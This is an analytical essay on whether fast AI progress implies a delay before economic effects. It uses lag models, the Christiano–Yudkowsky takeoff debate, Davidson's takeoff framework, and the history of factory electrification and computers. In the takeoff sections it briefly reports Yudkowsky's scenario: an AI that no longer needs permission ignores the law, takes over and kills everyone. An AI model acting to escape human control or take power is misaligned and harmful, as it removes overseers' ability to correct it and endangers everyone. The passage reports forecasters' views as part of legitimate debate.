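# Does faster progress in AI ability mean a delay before its economic effect?

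## What the claim says and how a delay is measured

General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from large amounts of data to do many tasks, including writing text, summarising documents and producing computer code. A few companies build the strongest models and replace them every few weeks or months. Insurers, hospitals, government offices and other organisations that might use these models change much more slowly. Many forecasters and executives conclude from this difference that the economic effect of AI will lag behind its abilities, perhaps by years.

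The consulting firm McKinsey stated the claim in its usual form in a 2026 paper. Models improve exponentially. Since 2023, the length of task they can reliably handle, measured by the time a human expert needs for it, has doubled roughly every four months. Growth in data centres, power grids and chip factories is closer to linear, and redesigning how a business and its people work takes years. McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, is consistent with this. Nearly nine in ten said that their organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function, but outside a group of high performers (6% of the sample), only about a quarter reported redesigning workflows around it. These are self-reports, and regular use in a single function is enough to count, so the first figure is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

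An official statement of the claim appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It states that commercial deployment "often lags behind capability improvements" and that the lag varies by sector. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match physicians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing infrastructure or money to integrate AI.

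Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether the gap between AI's ability and its economic effect will last. Some point to quick uptake in particular sectors and expect other organisations to follow once they see concrete gains and feel the competition. Others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology becomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, treats this as one of the cruxes of the field. Those who expect fast adoption argue that the slow spread of earlier technologies may not be a guide to one that can help with its own installation. Sceptics reply that counting user sign-ups proves little, because the economic effect depends on how deeply a technology enters production.

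Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He describes one fast exponential in what models can do and another, which follows from it, in their spread through the economy. He says this spread is "much faster than any previous technology, but it has its limits". He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after AI systems reach the level of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He allows that it could take five years, but doubts it. Amodei has a product to sell, but he also has a financial reason to forecast accurately, because Anthropic must order computing capacity a year or two ahead. He says that misjudging revenue growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

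### Six dates and the intervals between them

Arguments about the delay often confuse events that happen years apart, so the terms need clear definitions. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment means putting a system into regular use in real work, with the data access, checks and changed procedures this requires. Diffusion is the spread of a deployed technology across firms, occupations and countries. An economic effect is a measurable change in output, productivity, prices, employment or wages that AI has caused. The deployment lag is the time from when a system can first do a kind of work to when it is used widely enough to have an economic effect.

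Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University use a similar division into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan matches different kinds of evidence to the stages. Benchmarks, which are standard tests, measure what models can do. Uplift studies measure how much a product helps the people who have it, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators reflect the adaptation that comes last. A benchmark result can therefore show when a model has gained an ability, but not when anything changes in a firm.

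To measure a delay, it helps to distinguish six dates. The table gives them for a hypothetical AI system that drafts assessments of damage claims for insurers.

| Event | What happens in the invented case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A model drafts acceptable assessments in a test on old claims | March 2026 |
| Reliable performance at an acceptable cost | Its error rate matches a junior assessor's, and a draft plus a human check costs less than the assessor's time | September 2027 |
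| Product on sale | A software company offers it to insurers | January 2028 |
| Regular use in one firm | One insurer runs all its routine claims through it | October 2028 |
| Wide use | Insurers that handle half of all claims do the same | June 2032 |
| Visible change in economic statistics | Official figures show higher output per worker in insurance | March 2034 |

The software company counts from the launch to its first full customer and finds a lag of nine months, while an economist who counts from the demonstration to the official figures finds eight years. Both are correct, because they are measuring different intervals for the same product. The deployment lag as defined above runs from September 2027 to June 2032, a little under five years. It leaves out the first eighteen months after the demonstration, when the system could not yet do the work at a price an insurer would pay, and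 the last twenty-one months, when the effect existed but did not yet appear in the statistics.

Real estimates also use different start and end points. Bengio and colleagues start the clock for coding assistants at release and the clock for medical AI at human-level accuracy in research, so subtracting the first figure from the second doesn't show how much slower hospitals are than software teams. McKinsey's estimate that steam power took about a century runs from commercialisation to the peak effect on growth, which is a much later end point than wide use. Amodei's estimate of one to five years ends with revenue for AI companies, which is a sign of use, but customers can pay for a tool long before it changes their own output.

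"Wide use" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the share of people who use AI or the share of work hours in which they use it. Narayanan's slides give a figure of about 40% of American adults using generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, which would correspond to a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those shares are some years old and use has grown since, but the two measures still differ.

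Analysts most easily skip the date when AI performs reliably at an acceptable cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports a study that tried to determine this point for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The researchers identified 414 work tasks that such systems could take over, asked people who do them how accurate a system would have to be, and compared the cost of building it with the wages it would save. In their example, checking food quality takes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across the economy, only 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to work that a firm could automate at a profit. If suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the share could rise to as much as 88%.

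It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The vision systems in the study needed expensive customisation for each use, whereas a language model takes instructions in ordinary words, and Brookings itself notes that the economics of such models are not yet well understood. The study does show why it is hard to date an ability. Performance improves fairly regularly with more computing power and data, so the researchers argue that almost any level of performance is available at some price. On that view, saying that a system cannot do a task often amounts to saying that it costs too much, and the date from which the lag is measured depends on what price counts as acceptable.

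### Where the time goes

Once a system works at a tolerable price, a firm still has to connect it to its data and existing software. Amodei gives the examples of changing security permissions and rewriting an old program that checks code before release. He says the model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to. Somebody must then check what the system produces and answer for its mistakes. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper on rapid adoption, treats the costs of verification, quality assurance, liability and integration as reasons firms replace less labour with AI than is technically possible.

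Regulation adds an approval period in fields such as medicine, and may forbid some uses. Staff also need training, and managers need persuading. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) attributes the very uneven adoption of AI partly to training needs and to company policies that delay or restrict its use.

Reorganisation tends to be the slowest part. A firm that gives its assessors a drafting tool and changes nothing else will soon have drafts waiting for the same two people to approve them. To benefit, it must redesign the process around the tool. This takes complementary investment, which is spending on the new procedures, training, software and equipment that a technology needs before it produces gains. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson with the argument that a new general-purpose technology may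 at first show up as weak productivity figures for this reason.

A shortage of computing power can hold back every user at once. In 2023, according to McKinsey, buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for servers with Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip. By October 2025 the obstacle had shifted to data centres, and Microsoft had AI chips that it could not switch on because it lacked space with electricity. A new American power plant now typically takes about five years from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, compared with less than two in 2008.

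Adding these delays up may overstate the total, because they can overlap. If an insurer trains its staff while a regulator examines the product, only the slower of the two counts. It is also unclear how many of the delays shrink as models improve. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued in a June 2026 talk, summarised in Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, that such problems do not go away when a company scales up its model. That seems right for permits and liability law, but less obviously right for rewriting old software, which AI systems increasingly do. Whether faster AI progress lengthens the lag is a separate question that needs a formal model.

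### Three explanations for a small effect

High test scores alongside weak economic figures are not enough to establish a deployment lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a finding by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that AI had minimal effects on Denmark's labour market through early 2024. Any of three explanations could fit this finding. Danish firms may not yet have learned to use what the models could do, the models of that period may not have been able to do enough, or people may have used them and saved time, but too little to change wages or hours.

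On the first account, the ability exists and few people use it fully. Scott told his audience that today's models are "more capable than the things we're using them for". The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, calls the unused part a "model overhang"; OpenAI calls much the same thing capability overhang. All of these people work for companies that sell AI, so it suits them to say that the product is fine and the customers are slow. But the account can be tested. If it is correct, organisations with access to the same system should start using it at very different times and get very different results. Amodei's example is that individual developers and start-ups adopt Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code many months before large enterprises do, although a developer can set it up just as easily in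 either place.

On the second account, AI systems don't really have the ability. Patel (2025) put this view bluntly in a heading in *Thoughts on AI progress Dec 2025*: "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse). He explained his reasoning to Amodei. Hiring a person is slow and risky, yet firms do it constantly and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI system can read a company's files in minutes, and a firm that has vetted one copy can run as many more as it likes. If such systems could do the job, taking them on should be easier than hiring people. Patel suspects that they lack the capacity to learn a job over months as an employee does. Amodei disputes how much that matters, but he grants that unreliable computer use (operating ordinary programs through the screen) is one of the obstacles to deployment.

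Test scores cannot settle this dispute, because they may overstate ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems that do well in controlled tests often do worse in real conditions. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. If a lack of ability is limiting the use of AI, use should jump when a better model arrives, even if the firms that adopt it change little.

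The remaining possibility is that people use the ability, but its effect is small or badly measured. The effect may be small because the task is a minor part of the work, as with the baker's inspections, or because the extra output has little value; Scott warned his audience against mistaking activity for value. Official statistics may miss gains while firms are still investing in new ways of working, and users may report gains that do not exist. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. The evidence for this possibility would be heavy use alongside flat output, with independent measurements to check what users report.

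These explanations can all be true at once, even within a single firm, but they imply different timing. If unused ability is the main cause, the economic effect will keep arriving for years even if no laboratory ever releases a better model. If models still lack the necessary ability, the effect has to wait for better ones and could then come quickly. If the effect is simply small, it won't necessarily grow with time. If the problem is poor measurement, some of the effect may have happened already.

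## When a delay follows from faster progress, and when it does not

A small model shows what the usual inference, from fast AI progress and slow firms to a late economic effect, assumes. Suppose a capability appears at time t, meaning that a system can now do some kind of work reliably at an acceptable cost. It takes effect at

a(t) = t + L(t),

where L(t) is the deployment lag of a capability that appears at t. For the hypothetical system that drafts claim assessments, t is September 2027, L is a little under five years, and a is June 2032. The formula has no term for the pace of AI progress. Faster progress makes t earlier, because each capability appears sooner, and it can lengthen the delay only if it also makes L longer. Everything therefore depends on how L behaves as AI improves.

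### The same lag for every system

Suppose that every capability takes two years to deploy, and that ability, measured by the length of task a system can complete, doubles every four months, which is close to the measured rate. Effects then follow the same curve as capabilities, two years late. Ability doubles six times in those two years, so the best system can handle tasks 2^6 = 64 times as long as the systems in wide use can. If ability doubled only once a year, the difference would be 2^2 = 4-fold. Faster progress has made the capability gap sixteen times as wide, but the lag is two years in both cases. (A 64-fold difference in task length need not be a 64-fold difference in value.)

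Faster progress also brings the economic effect forward. Suppose some kind of work requires tasks 1,024 times as long as today's systems can manage, which is ten doublings away, and the effect comes two years after the capability. At one doubling a year, the capability appears after ten years and takes effect after twelve. At one doubling every four months, it appears after three years and four months and takes effect after five years and four months, almost seven years earlier. The lag's share of the total wait rises from a sixth to more than a third, which may be one reason deployment looks like the main obstacle when models are improving fast.

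### A queue, and a way out of it

A lag can grow if firms can make only a limited number of changes at a time. Suppose that AI becomes usable for ten more kinds of task each year, and that firms must reorganise to hand each one over. They hand over five a year, in the order they became available. After four years, AI is usable for 40 kinds of task and firms have handed over 20, which leaves a backlog of 20. A kind of task that becomes available then has to wait four years, whereas the first ones hardly waited at all.

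Here the lag does grow with the pace of progress. If 20 units arrive each year instead of ten, the backlog after four years is 60 units and the wait is twelve years. But firms still work through five units a year, so they reach the fortieth unit after eight years at either pace. That unit appears after two years at the faster pace and after four at the slower one, so its lag rises from four years to six. Even in the case most favourable to the usual inference, a longer lag does not imply that the benefit comes later.

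For a queue to form, arrivals must also exceed what firms can absorb. If four units arrive each year and firms can absorb five, no queue forms, and a modest acceleration in AI does not change the lag.

McKinsey's contrast between exponentially improving models and a roughly linear economy resembles a queue with accelerating arrivals. If five units arrive in the first year and arrivals double each year, while firms absorb five units a year, a unit arriving at the end of the fourth year waits 11 years, and one arriving at the end of the eighth waits 247. Rather than wait that long, a firm would skip most of the backlog and adopt the newest system.

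A firm might need a year to install a model and start a new installation every January. If a model comes out every quarter, beginning this January, and the firm installs them in order, then after four years it has installed four and is starting on the fifth, which is already three years old. If it installs the newest model each January instead, the model in use is always between one and two years old. That remains true if models come out every month, so skipping models returns the firm to a lag that doesn't depend on the pace of progress.

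Firms can skip a generation of AI models when a newer model can replace the old one using the same data connections, security permissions and checking procedures. Skipping is harder when one change prepares a firm for the next. An insurer that never used AI to draft assessments may lack the clean records and the managers experienced with AI's errors that it needs before letting AI settle claims on its own. It could buy the later system without the earlier one, but it would still have to do this preparation.

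A stronger version of this idea makes AI progress itself depend on deployment. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, attributes to them the view that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. If so, capabilities can't arrive faster than the economy takes them in, so no backlog builds up, and slow adoption shows up as slow progress. That would undercut the usual inference from faster progress to a delay. The commentary allows that developers can improve some abilities, such as writing computer code, largely in the laboratory, and that a system with superhuman coding skill might pick up other skills without much feedback from use.

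### A lag that shrinks as systems improve

Better systems may also be easier to deploy. They need less customisation, make fewer mistakes that somebody has to catch, and can do some of the installation work themselves. Suppose two capabilities appear a year apart and the lag is half a year shorter for the later one. They then take effect only half a year apart. Effects arrive at twice the pace of capabilities for as long as this continues. In general, the pace of effects relative to capabilities is

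1 / (1 + L′),

where L′ is the change in the lag per year. In the queue above, with ten units arriving and five absorbed, the lag grows by a year each year, so L′ = 1 and effects arrive at half the pace of capabilities. With a constant lag L′ is zero and the two paces are equal.

The table starts from a lag of seven years in 2026 and lets it fall at two different rates.

| Capability appears | Lag falls by half a year per year | Takes effect | Lag falls by a year and a half per year | Takes effect |
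|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 years | 2033 | 7 years | 2033 |
| 2028 | 6 years | 2034 | 4 years | 2032 |
| 2030 | 5 years | 2035 | 1 year | 2031 |

If the lag falls at the slower rate, four years of progress in AI reach the economy within two years, from 2033 to 2035. If it falls at the faster rate, later systems take effect first. The 2030 system takes effect in 2031, before firms have finished installing the 2026 and 2028 systems, which most firms will then abandon. To an outside observer, little would seem to happen until 2031, when several years' worth of improvement would arrive together. The dividing line is a lag that falls by exactly one year per year, so that every system takes effect on the same date.

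A shrinking lag speeds up economic effects only temporarily, because no lag can fall below zero. A seven-year lag that shrinks by half a year per year is gone after fourteen years, and from then on effects keep pace with capabilities. But the years before the lag disappears are the ones that matter for judging how much warning economic effects will provide, and the dispute among AI forecasters is largely about those years.

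### Christiano's intermediate systems

These forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from moderately to overwhelmingly powerful. The world changes abruptly in a fast takeoff, after a small group makes a breakthrough, while in a slow one growth accelerates across the broader economy or a large firm. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for the slow version in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world.

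One argument against Christiano is that present AI takes a long time to deploy, while a sufficiently powerful AI could deploy itself almost at once. Weaker systems might therefore have little effect before the powerful one arrives, even if the underlying ability had improved smoothly. Christiano answers that there will be systems in between, which will take an intermediate length of time to deploy, so the lag will shrink gradually.

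But a lag can shrink "gradually" at different rates, and the rate determines the order in which systems have their effects. If a five-year lag disappears over ten years of AI progress, it falls by half a year per year, and effects come quickly but in order. If the same lag disappears over four years, it falls by 1.25 years per year, and the powerful systems have their effects before the intermediate ones. Every intermediate system has an intermediate lag in both cases. If the lag declines steadily, it must take longer to disappear than its initial length, or the intermediate systems will arrive too late to have the effect that Christiano expects.

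He also offered a test that anyone can apply afterwards. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise doubles over eight years before it doubles over two. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 24 years. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, and doubling in four takes about 19%. The four-year doubling has to be over before the one-year doubling begins. If output stayed on trend through 2035 and then doubled in 2036, it would also double over the four years ending in 2036, but that interval would not count because it includes the one-year doubling.

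Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, restated the test as ratios in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). If output doubles in 24 years, then in eight, then in two, then in one, the ratios between successive doubling times are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one, and reports that Christiano's best guess in 2017 was about 2. The historical data Davidson uses give this guess some support. World output doubled over the 83 years to 1870 and again over the 33 years to 1913, a ratio of 2.5, and no ratio in his table, which starts at 5000 BC, reaches 3. But estimates for ancient economies are rough, and Davidson notes that the ratio may have exceeded 4 around the agricultural revolution, just before his table begins. His own best guess is that AI will produce a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settle slightly below 2,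 with a chance of more than 20% that one exceeds 8.

Because the test measures output, it includes the time that deployment takes, so AI could improve quite smoothly and still fail it. Suppose a system that could double world output in four years appears in 2032 and takes three years to deploy. The doubling would run from 2035 to 2039. If a much stronger system appears in 2036, takes six months to deploy and doubles output in a year, it interrupts the slower doubling less than halfway through. The test can be passed only if the intermediate systems are in wide use for long enough before something better replaces them. Christiano is not certain that they will be. Scott Alexander reports in his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

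### Yudkowsky's reply

In an online discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that most of the deployment lag consists of slow adoption, regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries", which have little to do with how good the technology is. He argues that if doubling world output were a priority, governments could open their borders and let people build houses. They forbid both, and he expects them to forbid AI systems from building houses too.

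Vaccines are his clearest example. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes to approval and other procedures. An AI that did the design in an hour would save 23 hours out of many months. A flawless translation system might come years before AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do) and make little difference to trade or cross-border hiring, because language is only one of the barriers. In both examples AI removes a step that wasn't the bottleneck, so L barely changes even though ability improves a great deal.

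Yudkowsky adds that prototypes are well ahead of products, and he expects the first AGI to be a research project much more advanced than anything on sale at the time. Its predecessors may be impressive in the laboratory and may even earn good money in some lightly regulated market, as a superhuman translator might, but that is far from doubling world output. He therefore expects output to stay on trend until very late. In his main scenario, growth stays at around 5% a year, never reaching 30% or 300%, until an AI that no longer needs anyone's permission kills everyone. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky has said, without joking, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because only the car needs government approval.

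Christiano and Yudkowsky thus agree that the most powerful systems will have almost no lag, but they disagree about how the lag will shrink. Christiano expects it to shrink gradually, while Yudkowsky expects it to stay roughly constant for a long time, then fall suddenly once an AI can get around the institutions that delayed earlier systems.

The plateau seems right for vaccines, cars and houses, but wrong for the whole economy. Nobody needs a permit to use AI to write software, draft an advertisement or analyse sales figures. If ability keeps improving, AI will tend to affect this kind of work first, and the average lag across everything AI can do will depend on how much of the economy that work makes up. Yudkowsky could accept this and still doubt that it is enough work to double world output in four years. He complains that nobody on Christiano's side concretely describes an AI general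 enough to have that effect but not general enough to improve itself, or explains why no one builds the more general kind in the meantime.

His cliff, however, depends on powerful AI ignoring the law. If humans keep control of such systems and the owners comply with regulation, the obstacles he lists apply to a superintelligent vaccine designer as much as to a mediocre one, and the plateau continues. Someone who accepts his account of bureaucracy but not his account of AI's behaviour should expect a longer deployment lag than either man does.

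The word "sooner" is also ambiguous. Christiano writes that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky objects that this is true only if one counts back from superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the large impact may also come later, counting from today. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the date when AI transforms the economy but disagree about whether that is early or late.

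### Two speeds of takeoff

Davidson addresses part of this confusion by distinguishing capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. For the economy, he measures this from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output to when the growth rate has risen roughly tenfold.

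A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles might keep advanced AI out of most of the economy and give way only over several decades, so that its economic effect grows much more slowly than its abilities. Or the delays might shorten as systems become more advanced, in which case the impact takeoff is faster than the capability takeoff, as it is in the model whenever L′ is negative. Davidson treats Yudkowsky's scenario as the extreme form of this, in which regulation holds the economic effect near zero until a hostile AGI takes over by force.

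He thinks the speed of impact is probably both more important than the speed of capability progress and harder to forecast. His model is most reliable for capability, and he says its figures for impact leave out various possible delays. In a shorter summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he adds that decisions about deployment affect impact much more than they affect capability.

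The estimate people tend to quote from his work is therefore about capability. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* says AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Alexander explains "can automate" as being smart enough in theory. Davidson's definition is stricter. He counts cognitive tasks, not whole jobs, and an AI can "readily" perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could complete them within a year if they made them a priority. A task that AI could do in principle, but only after a great deal of restructuring, doesn't count.

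This puts part of the deployment lag inside his definition of capability. Suppose a model can draft good claim assessments in 2027, but an insurer would need three years to clean up its records and rebuild its approval process. On Davidson's definition, AI can't readily do this work in 2027. The task counts once better models or better records have cut the adjustment to one year. For the same date of effect, his t is therefore later and his L shorter than if capability were measured from a successful test. Adding a full deployment lag from another source to his date counts some of the adjustment twice. Treating his date as the date of use underestimates the delay, because few firms make any given change their priority, and a regulator may not move faster for those that do.

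The one-year allowance could also be longer than the takeoff itself. Davidson would put the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at about 40% if training an AGI took about 10^31 operations instead of the 10^36 he assumes (both with the algorithms of 2020). In such a takeoff, a firm that began a one-year adjustment when AI could readily do a fifth of cognitive work would finish after AI had become able to do all of it. By then the system it had prepared for would be obsolete, so it might have done better to wait.

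### What the inference still needs

Fast progress and slow firms, then, imply a growing lag only if something also limits how quickly the economy can absorb AI. That limit has to be one that better AI doesn't remove and that firms can't avoid by skipping to the newest system.

The second half of the premise is harder to establish, because it isn't enough to observe that firms are slow today. In the earlier queue, ten units arrive each year and firms absorb five. If AI helps with the absorbing, so that yearly capacity rises steadily by 2.5 units over each year, the backlog peaks at five units after two years and is gone after four. With a fixed capacity, it would have been 20 units by then and still growing.

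Physical equipment is a better candidate. In Davidson's growth model, if factories, machines and technology stay as they are, then even an unlimited supply of cognitive work raises world output only about fourfold. A simplified version shows why. Let K be physical capital and N cognitive work, both set to 1 at the start, and let output be

Y = 1 / (½/√K + ½/√N)².

Output then starts at 1. Ten times as much cognitive work raises it to 2.3, and a hundred times as much raises it to 3.3. However large N becomes, output stays below 4 until K grows. (The formula weights the two inputs equally and uses a degree of substitution that, according to Alexander, Davidson takes from comparable economic settings.) Past a certain point, more and better AI mostly adds cognitive work that there is too little equipment to use.

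Whether this limit satisfies the premise depends on how fast AI could help to build the equipment. Alexander imagines taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone's cooperation, the Romans would need centuries to build the coal, oil, steel, aluminium and microchip industries it requires. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would design robots to build the factories, or find a quicker route using existing technology. Alexander concludes that people aren't clever enough to judge what something much cleverer could do. That seems fair for the long run, but the case for the limit is stronger over the next few years, because power plants and chip factories take a known time to build.

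Ajeya Cotra suspects that a disagreement of this kind now underlies much of the debate about AI risk. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that many people who aren't especially worried about catastrophe expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. She asks what would happen if, by 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, centuries' worth of technology would follow within months or less. On what forecasters call the slow view, AI would first have to automate the physical production of its own chips and equipment, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Sceptics think research would speed up modestly or continue at its old pace.

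Cotra also points out that people with the shortest timelines often have a milder version of AGI in mind, which makes the gap they expect between AGI and later developments seem longer. Similarly, measuring the deployment lag from an impressive test result makes the lag seem longer, even if nothing limits how fast the economy can absorb AI.

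## Electric motors and computers: two delays that can be dated

People who expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies often cite the electrification of factories, partly because economic historians can date both its beginning and its effect. Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared this slow spread with the slow start of computers. Edison and Swan introduced the electric lamp in 1879, and Edison's central power stations in New York and London followed in 1881. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

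### A motor on every machine

The table's horsepower counts and productivity indexes come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
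| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years and then rose by half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same break in total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably common to most factories.

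A typical factory of the 1880s had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms.

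During the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. One department could stop while the others kept running, and the factory typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel made up about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of that cost.

The large gain came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. With no shafts overhead, manufacturers could arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them, install travelling cranes, and put up lighter buildings. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and he was summarising manufacturers' estimates, so these figures may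 well be too high. Even if the true gain was only a quarter as large, it would still have been several times what a factory could save on coal.

Unit drive also makes the table harder to interpret. A machine with its own motor needs one strong enough for its heaviest load, while machines that share a motor rarely all need full power at once. Separate motors therefore often totaled five to seven times the horsepower of a shared one. Some of the rise in the electric share during the 1920s reflects this extra capacity, which stood idle much of the time.

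Factory records from North Carolina support the claim that electricity raised productivity. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used annual state reports on manufacturers from 1905 to 1926, when the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Better-run mills might have electrified first, so he compared each mill with its own earlier record. This removes lasting differences between mills, but not the effect of changes such as a new manager who both bought motors and made other improvements. Output and productivity rose in the factories that electrified relative to those that did not. Additional capital and energy explain little of the rise in output per worker, and Damron found no sign that the electrified factories were running night shifts or making better products. These results are what one would expect if the gain came from reorganising the work.

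### Why it took so long

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old factories and equipment that still worked. A manufacturer with a sound building and working line shafts could add a motor cheaply for a small gain, or replace everything at great expense for a large one. Most waited until they needed a new factory, and many built one in the investment boom of the 1920s. Devine knew of a shoe factory in Maine that ran on electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

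Damron also found other obstacles. Factories on water power were less likely to electrify than those on steam, which he takes as a sign that they had already sunk money into the older technology. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships and individual owners, who probably found it harder to raise the money. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid did not yet reach much further.

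But only part of the delay was a deployment lag. Electricity took 38 years from the first central stations to reach half of factory power, but the motors of 1881 could not have done the job. Before 1885 motors usually had less than one horsepower, and in 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. If the lag starts only when a technology can do the work at an acceptable cost, Crocker's 1901 report is a more reasonable starting point, and the lag was closer to twenty years than to forty. It was somewhat longer if wide use means unit drive, since shared motors remained common until the 1920s.

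Cheap power came later still. According to Atack and Bateman's table *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, factories in 1914 still generated their own electricity for more than half of their motor capacity. By 1919 they ran more of that capacity on purchased electricity than on their own. David and Wright date the large fall in the real price of purchased electricity to the years after 1914–1917, when big regional utilities were replacing small local ones. So part of what looks like reluctance among manufacturers who could not generate cheaply themselves was a wait for a better and cheaper product.

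Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. In the growth-accounting studies that Damron cites, electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth also rose with electrification in Britain, but by much less, from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suspect that schooling was part of the difference, because American high schools were producing workers who could easily learn new routines.

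### The computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had by then been buying computers for two decades, yet labour productivity outside farming grew by about 1.4% a year between 1973 and 1995, half the rate of the post-war boom, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025).

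David answered that it was too early to be disappointed. In 1900, the first lamp and power stations were about as old as Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor were in 1990. Companies had bought computers, but most had not yet reorganised their work around them.

David and Wright's own figures support a simpler explanation, that computers were still a small part of business equipment. In 1979 computers and related office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment. The share was about 5% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Even very productive computers could not have done much for national productivity at that scale, so on this account the effect Solow was looking for was still small, whether or not companies used their computers well.

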